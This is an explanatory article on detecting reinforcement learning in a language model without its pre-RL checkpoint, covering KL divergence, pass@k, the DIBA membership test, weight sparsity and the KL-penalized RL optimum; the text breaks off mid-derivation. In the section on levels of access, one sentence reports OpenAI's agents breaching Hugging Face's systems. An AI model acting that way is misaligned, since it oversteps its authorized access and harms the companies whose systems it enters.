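# Detecting reinforcement learning in a language model without its pre-RL checkpoint

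## What an auditor may want to know, and what access allows

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces an output, receives a numerical score for it, and is updated to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use RL late in training to make answers more helpful or to improve performance on mathematics, code and long tasks that involve tools. Outsiders sometimes need to know whether a developer used RL, and on what material. For instance, the owner of a benchmark may suspect that its problems ended up in someone's RL training. The most direct check is to compare the finished model with the saved copy from which RL started, known as the pre-RL checkpoint or reference model, but auditors often do not have that copy.

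### The stages of training

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Pretraining sets those probabilities by next-token prediction over trillions of tokens and produces a base model. Mid-training continues with the same objective on a smaller and more selective mixture of data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training. Post-training usually means supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the model to give high probability to example responses, followed by RL. The RL score can come from a reward model, which is a second network fitted to human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a final answer is correct. RL that uses an automatic check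 is called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Real recipes depart from this order. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens and mid-trained on about 1.9 trillion. Its developers then ran RL separately for each of five domains, starting each run from the final mid-training checkpoint, merged the five resulting models into one, and did SFT last. Lambert's (2026) textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a different sequence for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1: SFT on samples from an earlier RL-trained model, then large-scale RL, then SFT on about 800,000 samples built from the RL checkpoint's outputs, then more RL. At least two of R1's saved models could reasonably be called the pre-RL checkpoint, so an auditor has to specify which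 one they mean.

### One prompt under SFT and under RL

Suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 24 and the model has only four possible responses. Response A computes 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 and reaches 408. Response B computes 17 × 25 − 17 and also reaches 408. Responses C and D contain mistakes and reach wrong answers. Before any post-training, the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1.

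Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write the two objectives in matching notation, with $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$:

$$\text{SFT: } \max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] \qquad \text{RL: } \max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[r(x,y)]$$

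In SFT the response comes from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, while in RL the model generates it and it receives a score $r$. Suppose the SFT dataset pairs this prompt with B, and the toy model has one adjustable number (a logit) per response. An SFT step then raises B's logit in proportion to 0.8 and lowers those of A, C and D in proportion to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. A's logit falls even though A is correct, because A is not the response in the dataset.

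For RL, suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average score is 0.6. The push on each logit is the response's probability times the gap between its score and that average: +0.16 for A, +0.08 for B, −0.18 for C and −0.06 for D. The logits of both correct responses rise, but A's rises twice as fast because the model already produces A twice as often. Over many steps, A's lead over B widens even though both get the same reward.

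In practice, algorithms estimate this push from samples. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how GRPO, a common RLVR method, does this. GRPO draws a group of responses, subtracts the group's mean score from each score, and divides by the standard deviation. If the draws are A, A, B and C, each correct response gets a weight of about +0.58 and C gets −1.73. If all four draws are correct, every weight is zero and the reward on that prompt does not change the model. This matters to an auditor because Liu and colleagues found traces of RLVR hardest to detect on prompts that the starting model already solved consistently.

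### Entropy, KL divergence, pass@k and diversity collapse

Suppose RL ends with the four probabilities at 0.90, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01.

Entropy, $H(P) = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$, measures in bits how spread out a distribution is. Four equally likely responses give 2 bits, and a single certain response gives 0. The toy model's entropy falls from 1.85 bits to 0.61.

KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

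$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log_2 \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is 0.80 bits with the trained model as $P$ and the starting model as $Q$, but 1.14 bits with the two swapped, so the direction needs to be stated. A real model has too many possible responses to list, so in practice, as Lambert explains, one samples responses from $P$ and averages the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. Unlike entropy, which is a property of one model, KL divergence requires two, and most of the difficulty of auditing without a checkpoint comes from that requirement.

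Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For independent samples with success rate $p$ on a prompt, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$, which is then averaged over prompts. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 50% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, and RL changes those rates to 95% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 0.30 to 0.475, but average pass@20 falls from 0.94 to 0.50 because the trained model never solves the hard problem.

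Diversity collapse is a fall in the variety of a model's responses to the same prompt. In the toy model, the chance that two independent draws are the same response rises from 0.30 to 0.81. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's base model Qwen-2.5-7B-Base with two RLVR algorithms for 200 steps and sampled 32 responses to each of 300 training prompts at successive checkpoints. The responses steadily became less diverse in wording, logic and meaning. This decline is common, but some RL methods are designed to prevent it.

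### Three separate questions

An auditor who asks "Was this model trained with RL?" may mean any of several questions that need quite different evidence. The model-level question is whether the model had any RL at all. The prompt-level question is whether a particular prompt was in the RL training set. Another question is what the reward favoured.

Even the model-level question can't be answered without a definition of RL. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues class it as preference-based RL, but Jiang and colleagues use "RL" only for online methods, in which the model learns from responses it has just generated. A developer who used only DPO could therefore truthfully say either that the model was trained with RL or that it wasn't.

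Prompt-level tests are generally designed for models already known to have had RL. Zhang and colleagues define their problem as deciding whether a query belongs to the RL dataset of a model known to be RLVR-tuned, and Liu and colleagues assume that the auditor knows RLVR took place and can check whether an answer earns the reward. A positive result from such a test is therefore poor evidence that RL happened. RL's effects on the model as a whole also overlap with its effects on specific training prompts. Zhang and colleagues counted three-word fragments of mathematical reasoning that recurred in at least half of the responses to a prompt. Between steps 50 and 200 of training, the count rose from 856 to 4,673 on prompts in the training set and from 840 to 3,476 on prompts outside it. Most of the increase in rigidity was common to both groups, and only the gap between them helps identify which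 prompts the developer used.

The reward question resembles inverse reinforcement learning, which Lambert describes as approximating an agent's reward function from examples of its behaviour. Finding a reward that fits a model's behaviour would not settle the model-level question of whether the model was trained with RL. Jiang and colleagues show that SFT itself can be rewritten as RL with an implicit reward for reproducing the supplied response, so a reward may fit the behaviour of a model trained without RL.

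### How to score a test

A detection test gives each case a score. One common measure of the test's accuracy is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if three prompts from the training set score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two prompts from outside it score 0.5 and 0.2, the training prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

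The true positive rate (TPR) at a fixed false positive rate (FPR) is the share of true cases that a test catches when its threshold is set to keep false alarms at a stated rate. It matters more than AUC when a finding amounts to an accusation. Suppose a developer used 100 out of 10,000 candidate prompts. A test that catches 30% of them at an FPR of 1% flags 30 prompts correctly and 99 wrongly. A test that catches only 15%, but at an FPR of 0.1%, flags 15 correctly and about 10 wrongly. Liu and colleagues report results at an FPR of 0.1% alongside AUC to see how the test performs when it has to be precise.

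### Rival explanations for a suspicious model

An auditor may find that a model has low entropy, gives near-identical answers and reasons fluently step by step. RL would explain all three, but other training histories might too.

Pretraining, including mid-training, can give a model habits that people associate with RL before any RL takes place. About 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining data behind *K2-Horizon* are synthetic, and the collection includes material on reasoning and planning as well as data in the style of SFT. Mid-training then adds records of agents at work, already in the chat format. These stages also affect how a model responds to RL later. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment called OctoThinker in which the same GRPO recipe produced strong gains on Qwen and failed on Llama. The guide attributes the difference to the reasoning-heavy material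 in Qwen's mid-training. Weak traces can therefore come from real RL on a model that responds poorly to it. The auditor will seldom be able to look up what these stages contained. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) observes that frontier models now include mid-training but that little is public about how developers build it.

SFT on narrow data can produce the same entropy as RL. If the developer of the toy model had run SFT on response B until the probabilities were 0.05, 0.90, 0.04 and 0.01, the entropy would be 0.61 bits, exactly as after RL. Someone who knew the starting probabilities could tell the two apart, because RL raised the response that was already most likely, while SFT raised an unlikely response above it. With only the final model, an auditor would see a single peak in either case. SFT is known to reduce variety, and researchers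 have tried to prevent this. Jiang and colleagues, for example, describe a variant with an entropy term meant to preserve output diversity.

Distillation from an RL-trained model is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because the student has had only supervised training but imitates text from a model that had RL. Zhang and colleagues applied their detector, which relies on similarity among responses, to a distilled model, OpenR1-Distill-7B. It separated prompts used in the distillation from held-out problems with an AUC of 0.76, above its average of 0.70 on eight models trained with RL directly. They infer that the collapse toward similar responses partly carries over from teacher to student. A benchmark owner may welcome this, since the detector can pick up exposure through distillation as well as through RL. But a signal of this kind cannot separate a model that had RL from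 one that copied a model that did. Ordinary SFT raises a similar problem, since Singhal and colleagues note that SFT data is now mostly synthetic, and much of it comes from models that have been through post-training.

### Levels of access

How far an auditor can get with these rivals depends on what the developer hands over, or what is public.

| What the auditor holds | What becomes measurable |
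|---|---|
| Sampled text only | Success rates, pass@k, similarity among responses to one prompt |
| Token probabilities | Entropy, and the probability of text that the interface will score |
| Final weights | Internal activations, and the effect of further training on the model |
| Final weights plus the pre-RL checkpoint | KL divergence, changes in success rate, changes in the weights |
| Training records | Prompts, rewards and order of stages, as the developer logged them |

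The terms black-, grey- and white-box access are used too inconsistently for this purpose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts training data and logs in a separate category, "outside-the-box", while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) puts checkpoints and training data under white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts token probabilities as grey-box access. The "grey-box" auditor of Liu and colleagues, however, has the weights and a reference model, but lacks labelled samples from the same task distribution as the developer's RL data. The levels also don't form a strict order, since an auditor might have a public pre-RL checkpoint but only text from the finished model.

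How much more access helps an auditor depends on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied access, number of queries and computing power together on three tasks. Access was decisive for catching a developer who reported false outputs, but it mattered less than the other two for estimating a fairness gap. None of the tasks was RL detection. They cite an earlier auditing game that is closer to the reward question, in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team limited to an API did not.

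Most outside auditors have access closer to the API team's. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that evaluators rarely if ever receive training data or model internals. Goyal and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They report that the three researchers who carried out the only external investigation had six days at OpenAI's offices and could not query the main model involved.

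### Why the checkpoint is often missing

Zhang and colleagues write that many recent releases provide only the RLVR-tuned model, without the checkpoint it started from or the RL data. They give no count, but *K2-Horizon* also says that developers rarely release the intermediate states of open-weight models. Two exceptions are *K2-Horizon* itself, which comes with 380 checkpoints covering every training stage, and the model in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), whose developers released the checkpoint from each stage.

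Liu and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that the starting model, or a near-equivalent, is often available, because developers who build on a public model commonly have to disclose its family and because fingerprinting methods can match a model to its ancestor. This is plausible for small teams that apply RL to someone else's open model. The models on which Zhang and colleagues tested their detector include one such case, DAPO-Qwen-32B, whose developers started from the openly released Qwen series. The argument is much weaker for a company that pretrains its own model and publishes only the last version. It can also fail when the base model is public, if the developer ran private SFT on it before RL, because only the developer then has the pre-RL checkpoint.

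## Testing with the pre-RL checkpoint in hand

An auditor who has the pre-RL checkpoint can give both models the same prompts and measure what changed. The most fully documented test is Divergence-in-Behavior Auditing (DIBA), which Liu and colleagues built for the prompt-level question. It works moderately well. Showing that a change came from RL rather than SFT requires other comparisons, most of which come from research on how training works rather than auditing.

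### How the comparison works

For each candidate prompt, the auditor does the following:

1. Sample eight responses from the final model and eight from the pre-RL checkpoint.
2. Mark every response right or wrong with an automatic check, and average the marks for each model.
3. Run the final model's eight responses through both models, and record the probability each model gives to every token.
4. Turn those probabilities into log-ratios, average them over the eight responses, and pass the averages and the two success rates to a classifier.

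DIBA uses the success rates from step 2 as its reward-side features. Liu and colleagues call the final model's rate the FT Score (for "fine-tuned") and the checkpoint's rate the Base Score. They expect RLVR to raise success more on prompts used in training than on similar prompts that were not.

The policy-side features measure how far the model's token probabilities have moved. The main one uses an estimator of KL divergence known as k3. For a token that the final model has generated, let $r$ be its probability under the checkpoint divided by its probability under the final model. Then

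$$k_3 = r - \log r - 1, \qquad r = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{ft}}(\text{token})}$$

and DIBA averages this over the tokens of each response and then over the eight responses. The simpler estimate of KL divergence is the average of $-\log r$. It is correct in the long run, but single values can be negative, so a handful of samples gives a noisy result. The extra term $r - 1$ averages to zero over samples from the final model, so adding it leaves the long-run average unchanged, and the sum can never be negative.

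The toy model from the previous section shows the difference between the two estimates, treating each of its four responses as a single token. RL cut the probability of response B from 0.20 to 0.05, so for B, $r$ is 4, the simple estimate is −1.39 and k3 is 1.61. For A, the simple estimate is 0.81 and k3 is 0.26. Weighted by how often the trained model gives each response, both estimates average 0.56 in natural-log units, which is the 0.80 bits computed earlier. The averages match only if the samples come from the same trained-model distribution as the probabilities in the ratio. DIBA samples at a temperature of 0.5, which favours likely tokens, and excludes the least likely ones. Unless the auditor applies the same settings to the probabilities, the result is a drift score, not a true KL divergence.

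The two remaining policy-side features are the log-ratio of the whole response, averaged over the eight responses, and the same log-ratio divided by the response's length after file compression, which discounts repetitive text. The policy-side features overlap considerably, because the whole-response log-ratio is the simple estimate of KL divergence.

The classifier combines a random forest with logistic regression. It has to learn from labelled prompts, which the auditor already knows to be in or out of a model's training set. In the main experiments, these came from the same pool as the prompts under test, a setting Liu and colleagues describe as an upper bound. An outside auditor would usually have to make labelled prompts by training a stand-in model, and the classifier transfers poorly when the stand-in and the target were trained with different RL algorithms.

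### How well DIBA identifies training prompts

Liu and colleagues trained the 3B and 7B instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5 with GRPO and with DAPO, a GRPO variant that drops the KL penalty and skips any prompt whose sampled responses all succeed or all fail. Both the training prompts (members) and the comparison prompts (non-members) came from the test split of MATH, a set of competition problems, and from a variant of it.

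They also split the prompts into three groups by the two models' success rates and used a separate classifier for each group. Both models got every response right on "already-mastered" prompts and every response wrong on "never-learned" prompts. The remaining prompts were "actively learned".

| Run | AUC, all prompts | TPR at 0.1% FPR, all prompts | AUC, already mastered | AUC, never learned | AUC, actively learned |
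|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 3B | 0.713 | 0.073 | 0.551 | 0.687 | 0.765 |
| DAPO, 3B | 0.835 | 0.154 | 0.518 | 0.559 | 0.912 |
| GRPO, 7B | 0.749 | 0.084 | 0.525 | 0.661 | 0.877 |
| DAPO, 7B | 0.819 | 0.107 | 0.485 | 0.528 | 0.937 |

Most of the signal comes from prompts the model was actively learning, which make up about half of each run. On these prompts, DIBA's true positive rate was between 13% and 28% at a 0.1% false positive rate. On prompts the model had already mastered, DIBA did little better than guessing, which fits the fact that GRPO gives a prompt's responses zero weight when they all get the same score.

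The same arithmetic applies to the never-learned prompts, yet DIBA found a modest signal for them under GRPO. One possible reason is that the GRPO runs kept a small KL penalty, which still applies to a prompt when its rewards are all equal, whereas DAPO drops such prompts from the batch. Another is that the model may sometimes have succeeded during training on prompts where it failed eight out of eight attempts. Liu and colleagues do not test either explanation.

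The breakdown covers only 508 prompts per run, members and non-members together, and the paper does not give the split. One false alarm among 508 prompts would already be a rate of 0.2%, so "0.1% FPR" can only mean a threshold that no non-member in the test passed. Even if all 508 had been non-members, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.6%. The TPR column is therefore useful for comparing methods, but 0.1% is not a reliable estimate of the chance of a false accusation.

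Training was also long. A full run made 60 passes over the training prompts and sampled 16 responses per prompt in each pass, for a total of 960 responses per prompt. DIBA performed close to chance early in training, and its AUC rose as the success rate on training prompts increasingly exceeded the rate on held-out ones. A developer who makes one or two passes over a large prompt set may leave much less evidence to detect. However, a long run is evidently not always necessary. Liu and colleagues also ran GRPO for just two passes on a tool-use dataset and reported an AUC of about 0.70 and a TPR of about 23% at 0.1% FPR.

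DIBA's false alarms are mostly easy prompts. The pre-RL checkpoint already did well on them, and RL on other problems raised their success rates further, so those rates look like the ones for training prompts. Their token probabilities usually changed only a little.

### What the checkpoint adds

DIBA's FT Score, which ranks prompts better than any other single feature in the main runs, does not need the pre-RL checkpoint. Liu and colleagues define it as the final model's average mark, although in their discussion of feature importance they describe it as the improvement in correctness from the base model to the final one.

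An experiment with a model that takes images as well as text gives separate figures for each feature. When the model was trained with GRPO, the final model's success rate alone classified prompts with an accuracy of 0.663, compared with 0.679 for the full method. Accuracy was 0.514 with the k3 feature alone and 0.474 with the checkpoint's success rate alone, where guessing gives 0.5.

The success rate probably looks like a better sign of training in these experiments than it would in a real audit. Members and non-members came from the same pool, so they should have been about equally hard for the starting model, and a higher success rate on members afterwards points to training. In a real audit, the suspect prompts might be easier than the comparison prompts, and the auditor would need the checkpoint, or some other measure of difficulty, to find out.

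The success rate fails as a test at a low false positive rate, even in favourable conditions. In the 7B GRPO run, it identified almost no training prompts at a 0.1% false positive rate. With eight samples, it can take only nine values, and many non-members also score eight out of eight, so no threshold selects only members. The strongest single feature at this false positive rate was k3, which, unlike the success rate, requires the pre-RL checkpoint.

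It would be natural to conclude that the checkpoint's token probabilities do most of the work at low false positive rates, but the ablation in the paper's appendix suggests otherwise. Liu and colleagues introduce it as removing one feature at a time, but they also write that only the FT Score is left at the end, so the removals must be cumulative:

| Features left in the classifier | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
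|---|---|
| All | 15.4% |
| Without the compression feature | 15.3% |
| Also without k3 | 14.6% |
| Also without the log-ratio (only the two success rates left) | 11.4% |
| Also without the checkpoint's success rate (only the FT Score left) | 0.0% |

Comparing the two models' success rates gives about three quarters of the full result without any token probabilities. A prompt stands out if its success rate rises from one in eight with the pre-RL checkpoint to eight in eight with the final model, but eight in eight with the final model alone is unremarkable. An auditor who can only get text out of both models may therefore still be able to run a fair part of this test.

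This is a single ablation that removed features in one order, and its starting value matches that of the 3B DAPO run. Removing k3 first may understate its usefulness, because the log-ratio carries much of the same information. The 3B DAPO run was also unusual. In the other three runs, the training prompts that DIBA identified most confidently had drifted further than most non-members, but in this run they ranked low on the drift features. A rule that treats large drift as a sign of training would have failed there. DIBA succeeded because its classifier learned from labelled prompts whether high or low drift indicated training.

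Having the checkpoint helps little if the test is badly chosen. Older membership tests score a fixed string, such as the reference solution to a problem, by the probability the model assigns to it. Liu and colleagues applied four such scores to each of the four runs, then subtracted the checkpoint's score on the same string. The subtraction improved the AUC in only four of the 16 cases, never by more than 0.023, and the highest AUC after subtraction was 0.598. RLVR does not train on the reference solution, so there is little reason to expect that string's probability to reveal much.

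### Pass@k curves and the question of RL or SFT

None of DIBA's experiments includes a model trained by SFT on the suspect prompts. Such a model would probably trigger the test to some extent, since SFT on correct solutions also raises success rates and changes token probabilities. To attribute a change to RL, an auditor needs a measurement that distinguishes RL from SFT.

Pass@k is one candidate. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RLVR models with their starting models on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The RLVR models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32B starting model was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts. In a training run that Yue, Chen and colleagues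 did themselves, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

A model given so many attempts might reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning on the hardest problems by hand. The starting model had solved 25 of the hardest problems in GSM8K, a school-level problem set, and had produced at least one valid line of reasoning on 24 of them.

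The comparison with distillation is the most valuable part for an auditor. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a Qwen model trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1 outputs. Its pass@k curve stayed well above its starting model's throughout. Having the starting model therefore makes distillation easier to tell from RL.

Low entropy does not fully explain the crossing. Yue and colleagues raised the RLVR model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's, and it still fell behind at large k. They also measured the perplexity of the RLVR model's answers under the starting model. Perplexity is low when a model gives a text high probability, and these answers fell in the lower part of the range for the starting model's own answers, so RLVR had favoured answers that the starting model was already likely to give. This check covered only two problems, with 16 responses from each model.

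Crossing curves are therefore good evidence against distillation from a stronger model, but weaker evidence for RL. Rejection sampling, which means sampling a model's own answers and running ordinary SFT on the correct ones, also sharpens the model and might well produce the same crossing. Yue and colleagues do not include a model trained this way. SFT on a narrow set of solutions could also leave a model unable to solve some problems it used to solve occasionally.

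Curves that do not cross do not rule out RL, either. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, against Yue and colleagues, that RL with a suitable curriculum can improve a model's reasoning beyond that of its base. If so, some RL-trained models will outperform their pre-RL checkpoints at every k, as the distilled model did. Yue and colleagues themselves leave open whether a model given more RL training would eventually overtake its base.

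### KL drift and unchanged weights

RL also tends to move a model less than SFT does. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics questions with GRPO and with SFT. They measured the KL divergence from the starting model on held-out problems at 20 checkpoints from each run. The divergence rose sharply early on under SFT and then levelled off, while under GRPO it grew slowly and levelled off much lower.

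Rajani and colleagues point out two other differences between the runs. The SFT run used a learning rate about 50 times higher (5e-5 against 1e-6), because GRPO became unstable at higher rates and SFT achieved little at lower ones. The SFT text came from DeepSeek-R1, whereas GRPO used the model's own outputs. An auditor usually has only the checkpoints from before and after training, and a small KL divergence between them could also come from SFT that used a low learning rate or stopped early.

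RL also leaves far more of the weights unchanged than SFT does. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after each training stage and found that 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights were unchanged after RL, but only 6% to 15% after SFT. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a stricter definition of "unchanged" and found 36% to 92% for RL and typically 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT. In one case, where both models came from the same base, Qwen3-14B, SFT left 18.8% of the weights unchanged and GRPO left 68.3%.

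On these figures, the share of unchanged weights looks like an excellent model-level test. But Mukherjee and colleagues also varied the kind of text that the model trained on, and the results no longer split along the line between SFT and RL:

| Training | Text it trained on | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) | The model's own responses | 86.0% |
| SFT with rejection sampling | The model's own correct responses | 91.2% |
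| SFT with repeated rejection sampling | The model's own correct responses | 69.4% |
| DPO after SFT on similar data | Text close to the model's own | 81.4% |
| DPO without such SFT (Zephyr) | Text unlike the model's own | 7.7% |
| Ordinary SFT | Text unlike the model's own | 6.8% |

So the count of unchanged weights mainly shows whether the training text resembled what the model would have written anyway. On-policy RL always trains on such text, and SFT does when the developer uses the model's own answers. The KL penalty that developers add to keep the model close to its starting point made hardly any difference. GRPO left 69.8% of weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

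Rounding produces much of the effect. Developers usually release weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that stores only a few significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a single update has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size before the stored value changes. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. If each training step moves the weight by about the learning rate, the stored value changes after about 26 steps in the same direction at 3e-6, a learning rate in the usual range for RL. It changes after two steps at 5e-5, the learning rate in Rajani and colleagues' SFT run.

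The same paper identifies the learning rate as the main control on sparsity. Consistent with this, *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that sparsity was weak in a 32-bit format and strong in bfloat16, so "unchanged" means unchanged after rounding. An auditor who finds a sparse update can infer that the updates were small. RL is the most common reason, but not the only one.

The share of unchanged weights falls a little as RL continues. In one run that Mukherjee and colleagues followed, it declined and settled near 80%, and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also reports a gradual decline. But 86% of R1-Zero's weights were still unchanged after more than 8,000 steps, so a long RL run doesn't necessarily end up looking like ordinary SFT.

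### The shape of the update and the model's internal features

Counting unchanged weights cannot distinguish RL from rejection sampling, but comparing the weight matrices' singular values before and after training may work better. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it amplifies its input along different directions. *ISO* (2026) compared a distilled model and an RLVR model that both started from Qwen2.5-14B. Distillation changed the singular values throughout, while the RLVR model's stayed several orders of magnitude closer to the originals. Because the comparison included only one model of each kind, it cannot show whether the difference came from RL itself, the training text or the learning rate.

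Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, separated those causes more carefully. They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each matrix, and they changed one ingredient at a time:

- SFT on reference solutions;
- SFT on the model's own correct answers;
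- the same stored answers, including the wrong ones, each weighted by its reward minus the average reward for that prompt;
- full GRPO, with fresh answers sampled during training.

The runs covered eight models and used the same prompts, batch size and learning rates throughout. The quantity tracked in each run was the effective rank of the correction, which is 1 if all the change lies along a single direction and 16 (the maximum here) if it is spread evenly.

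Under GRPO, the effective rank fell during training at every learning rate. Under SFT, it rose after about 25 steps at moderate learning rates but fell at very low and very high ones. SFT on the model's own answers behaved like ordinary SFT, but subtracting the average reward, as GRPO does, made it behave like GRPO.

This is promising because it separates GRPO from rejection sampling, which the count of unchanged weights does not. An auditor would still have trouble using it, since the contrast is in how the rank changes during training, and the checkpoints from before and after RL don't show that. The contrast also disappears at some learning rates, and the auditor may not know which rate the developer used. Liu, Wang and colleagues studied LoRA, so the result may not hold if the developer trained all the weights.

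Other researchers look at the model's internal activations. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses crosscoders, which learn a common dictionary of internal features for two models, to compare a base model with its SFT and RL versions. In each pair, the two models shared most features. SFT and RL differed in the few features that belonged mainly to one model.

When two models differ in only a small minority of features, the difference may be no larger than chance variation between two runs of the same recipe. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured this variation on Qwen3-1.7B in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They mapped which internal features were active together, kept the 10,000 strongest links, and defined the distance between two models as the share of links they did not have in common. A short SFT run moved the model 0.057 to 0.061 from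 its starting point, clearly more than the 0.034 to 0.038 between SFT runs that differed only in their random seed. The GRPO runs were 0.034 to 0.039 from the starting point and 0.035 to 0.039 from one another, so GRPO's effect was no larger than the variation between reruns, even though it had improved the model's accuracy on its task.

The GRPO runs were light, at 100 to 300 steps, and trained all the weights, while the SFT runs used LoRA, so the results don't cleanly compare the two methods. Chen and colleagues treat the GRPO result as a failure to detect a change, not as proof that none occurred. Auditors should too, because real RL can change a model's internals too little for this method to detect. Even the clear SFT result has limited statistical weight, because with four reruns this kind of comparison cannot produce a p-value below 0.2, however large the effect. The measurement is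 also sensitive to hardware, since rebuilding the map on a different type of GPU shifted it about as much as changing the random seed did.

Their most useful finding for an auditor is that RL did not cause the concentration of links in the GRPO model, where a few internal features received a very large share. The starting model had the same concentration, with 1% of the active features receiving 42.7% of the total weight. An auditor with only the GRPO model could easily have attributed the concentration to RL.

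Every comparison in this section measures all the changes made between the two saved models, so the auditor needs the checkpoint from immediately before RL. If only the raw base model is available and the developer ran SFT before RL, SFT will have changed most of the weights, and a sparse RL update on top will not be visible. SFT after RL, as in *K2-Horizon*, hides the RL update in the same way. A dense update is therefore not evidence against RL unless the developer's records show that nothing else happened between the two checkpoints.

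## Why the final model's outputs cannot by themselves prove RL

Every comparison in the previous section needed the pre-RL checkpoint. Without it, no number of queries to the final model can prove RL, even if an auditor draws thousands of responses to each prompt or reads the exact probability of every token. Any final model, however it was trained, is the best possible result of RL from almost any starting model under some reward. Supervised training can also, in principle, copy an RL-trained model exactly. These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out tests that usually work on the models developers actually build.

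### The optimum of RL with a KL penalty

Many RL recipes subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For one prompt $x$, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of drift and, from here on, logarithms are natural unless the text gives bits. If training could choose any distribution over responses, the best choice would be

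$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)$$

Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To see why this is the best choice, write the objective as a single sum and collect the logarithms:

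$$\begin{aligned} J(\pi) &= \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] \\ &= -\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{Z(x)\,\pi^*(y\mid x)} \\ &= \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big) \end{aligned}$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectory, so the result also covers multi-step tasks.

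The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model is the prior, the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. Korbak et al. prove that KL-penalized RL and this Bayesian inference problem have the same solution, but they make no claim about recovering the prior. An auditor with only the final model has only the posterior, which many combinations of prior and evidence could produce.

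### Any starting model fits under some reward

Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

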